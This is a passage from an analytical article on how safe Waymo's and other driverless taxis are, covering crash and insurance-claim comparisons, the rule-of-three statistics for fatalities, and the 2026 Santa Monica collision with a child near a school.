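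IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows why such descriptions need to be treated with care. Jang had a language model read companies' crash descriptions and identify which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, records of where the vehicles touched showed that the driverless car struck the other vehicle. The model identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them, apparently because of how the companies had described the crashes.

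The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo itself compared Waymo's liability insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers, so the comparison isn't fully independent. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims per mile than human drivers in general, and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, Waymo still had 86 and 90 per cent fewer, so its advantage doesn't come mainly from having newer cars.

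These results are better than IIHS once expected. Its 2020 study, *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, estimated that cars that perceive better than people and never become incapacitated would prevent only about a third of crashes. To prevent the rest, they would also need to make safer choices than people do. Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit, which may explain part of the difference.

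### Empty taxis and rear-end collisions

Driverless taxis often run empty, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. In Jang's data, 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, somebody was injured in 44 per cent when the driverless car was occupied and 14 per cent when it was empty, compared with 66 per cent for human-driven vehicles. Jang calculates that empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of these crashes that injure someone.

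That gap is in the share of crashes that injure someone. If the crashes of Waymo's empty cars had been as harmful as those of its occupied ones, Jang's figures imply that there would have been about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, which is still 72 per cent below the benchmark. This is only a rough test, because the two sets of crashes cover different years. Waymo makes a better argument from crashes that set off an airbag, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. These crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes, so empty seats can't be the main reason for the fall in injuries.

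Rear-end collisions show the smallest improvement in Waymo's table, mostly because other drivers cause them. Jang found that driverless cars were the rear car in such crashes about 12 times for every 100 times they were the front car, with a confidence interval of 5 to 23. Human drivers are in front and behind equally often. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than into the back of human-driven cars, whereas braking abruptly for harmless objects would make such crashes more likely. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did.

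### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, and a fleet can go a long way without one by luck. The formula for unseen hazards applies to deaths too: at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

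Statisticians call this the rule of three. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied it to driverless cars, using an American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars were below that rate, a company would need

$$n = \frac{3}{1.09/100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. Each death increases the distance:

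| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be slightly too few to show that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, even if there had been no deaths, and its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo taxi, and a man in another car died. At the national rate, we would expect about three deaths over Waymo's mileage. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have one death or none over that distance about a fifth of the time.

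Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths and says it hasn't driven far enough to test whether its rate differs from that of human drivers. Its category of serious injury or worse includes deaths, so at most about three of the crashes it has classified can have been fatal. The San Francisco crash also shows why a count of deaths is a poor measure of how a car drives, since the taxi was stopped in traffic and probably couldn't have done anything that mattered. But leaving such crashes out would require someone to assign blame, and Waymo would have an interest in the answer.

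The national rate is also a poor standard for city taxis. It includes motorways and country roads, and it divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas a fleet's record includes every death in a crash involving one of its cars. A proper benchmark would count the vehicles involved in crashes on the same streets.

Waymo has also reconstructed human drivers' fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in their place. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many familiar kinds of fatal crash. The study can't show whether driverless cars would cause new kinds, because it included only crashes that human drivers had.

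### Tesla and other small fleets

None of this evidence shows how safe other companies' cars are. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the others don't publish their driverless mileage. Tesla's driverless record is much smaller than Waymo's. Its taxi service started in Austin in 2025 with an employee in each car to watch the road, so those miles can't show how the cars drive unsupervised. Tesla has also redacted the descriptions in its federal crash reports, so outsiders can't analyze them as Teoh and colleagues analyzed Waymo's. A reader may learn that a Tesla taxi hit something, but not who caused the crash or whether the situation was unusual.

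A small fleet can show fairly quickly that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but serious injuries take much longer to compare. Waymo's human benchmark for Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so by the rule of three, a company could show that it beats the benchmark by driving about 900,000 miles without an injury crash. The benchmark for serious-injury crashes is 0.17 per million miles, so the company would need about 18 million miles without one. Until Tesla publishes its mileage and crash descriptions, the public can't compare even its overall injury-crash rate with the benchmark.

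### Surprise and the Santa Monica collision

Human drivers react more slowly when they don't expect trouble. They have to notice a change, stop expecting a clear road, and move a foot to the brake. A driver who expects to brake may do this in about 0.7 seconds, while a surprised driver may need 1.5 seconds or more, and one looking at a phone takes even longer. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels about 9 m in an extra 0.8 seconds.

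A driverless car handles sudden surprises better than a person does, because it watches in every direction and doesn't get tired. People do better when a surprise unfolds slowly and they have to make sense of it, as the journalist Hogan had to when he first saw police cars weaving across a freeway. Sudden events presumably cause more crashes than slow ones, so crash rates mostly reflect the surprises that driverless cars handle better.

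The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, which lowers the standard. Waymo therefore also uses a computer model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger. In the model, the driver expects other road users to carry on normally, and starts to brake once enough evidence builds up that they won't. Waymo can run its own software and the model through the same traffic conflict and compare the results.

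It used this model after one of its taxis hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of a car in a queue near her school at about 8:30 am and crossed quickly in front of it and behind a large SUV. The empty taxi was coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. It braked, hit her and stopped almost at once. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

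Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the taxi had slowed to under 6 miles per hour when it hit her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. This is plausible, because the simulated driver would only have had to brake about 0.3 seconds later than the software. If both braked at 7 metres per second squared, the taxi started to brake about 3.6 m before the impact and the simulated driver about 1.3 m before it. But the estimate is sensitive to that delay. A driver who braked a tenth of a second sooner would have hit her at about 12 miles per hour, and one who braked a tenth of a second later at about 16.

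Waymo's statement gives the model's result but not its inputs, such as when the girl first became visible or what the simulated driver expected near a school. Waymo calls the model peer-reviewed, but peer review of the model does not cover its use for this particular crash. Waymo wrote the software, built the model, chose the inputs and announced the result within days of the collision. An investigator with the video could run the same comparison and might agree, but readers can't check the result from the statement. electrive's *It did brake* (2026) also criticised Waymo for expressing no regret to the child or her family.

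A larger problem is that the comparison starts with both drivers already going 17 miles per hour. A careful person might have driven more slowly past a school at drop-off time. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, the distance the taxi took to slow from 17 to 6 miles per hour would have been enough to stop it from $\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 16$ miles per hour. So the taxi would probably have stopped in time at 15 miles per hour, the limit in the zone that ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. The girl would also have had slightly more time to get across.

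NHTSA (2026) is investigating whether the taxi was cautious enough, given the time of day and the children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The model can't show whether it was, because it tests how a driver reacts to a danger, not how the driver approaches a place where one is likely.

A child who runs out between cars is a familiar hazard, so the collision is weak evidence of how driverless cars handle unanticipated situations. It does show that a car can react faster than a person and still leave too little room to avoid a collision.

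### Harm that a crash rate leaves out

A Waymo taxi passed a stopped school bus in Austin that January without crashing, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The incident therefore adds to Waymo's mileage but not to its crash count, as does driving into a closed freeway lane without hitting anyone. Unanticipated situations would often first appear in near misses like these, and a company could have many of them before one ended in an injury.

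Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police databases don't count untouched vehicles either. If a driver swerves to avoid a stopped Waymo taxi and hits a wall, the comparison omits the crash. Crash statistics also exclude delays to ambulances, like the one during the San Francisco blackout.

The comparison covers only surface streets in five areas with hardly any snow, so it provides little evidence about how safely the cars would drive in a Minneapolis winter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways and interstates, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use during the IIHS study. Waymo says it still has too few freeway miles for a comparison, and California has since banned its driverless cars from freeways.

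Even on the streets it covers, the crash record reflects the whole service, including the remote staff who respond to the cars' requests for guidance and the managers who suspend trips when roads may flood. The record is a fair way to judge whether the service is safe for the public, but it can't show how safe the cars would be without that help.

An average also can't include a disaster that hasn't happened, and this could matter a great deal if rare, extreme events account for much of the risk. Waymo's figures give some idea of how bad a disaster would have to be to cancel out the crashes its cars have avoided. Its cars have had about 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. Suppose an earthquake struck San Francisco with 829 driverless taxis on the road, as many as drove in the affected area during the blackout. About one taxi in 15 would have to cause a serious crash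 that a human driver would have avoided. That would be an extraordinary failure, though an earthquake would test every taxi at once.
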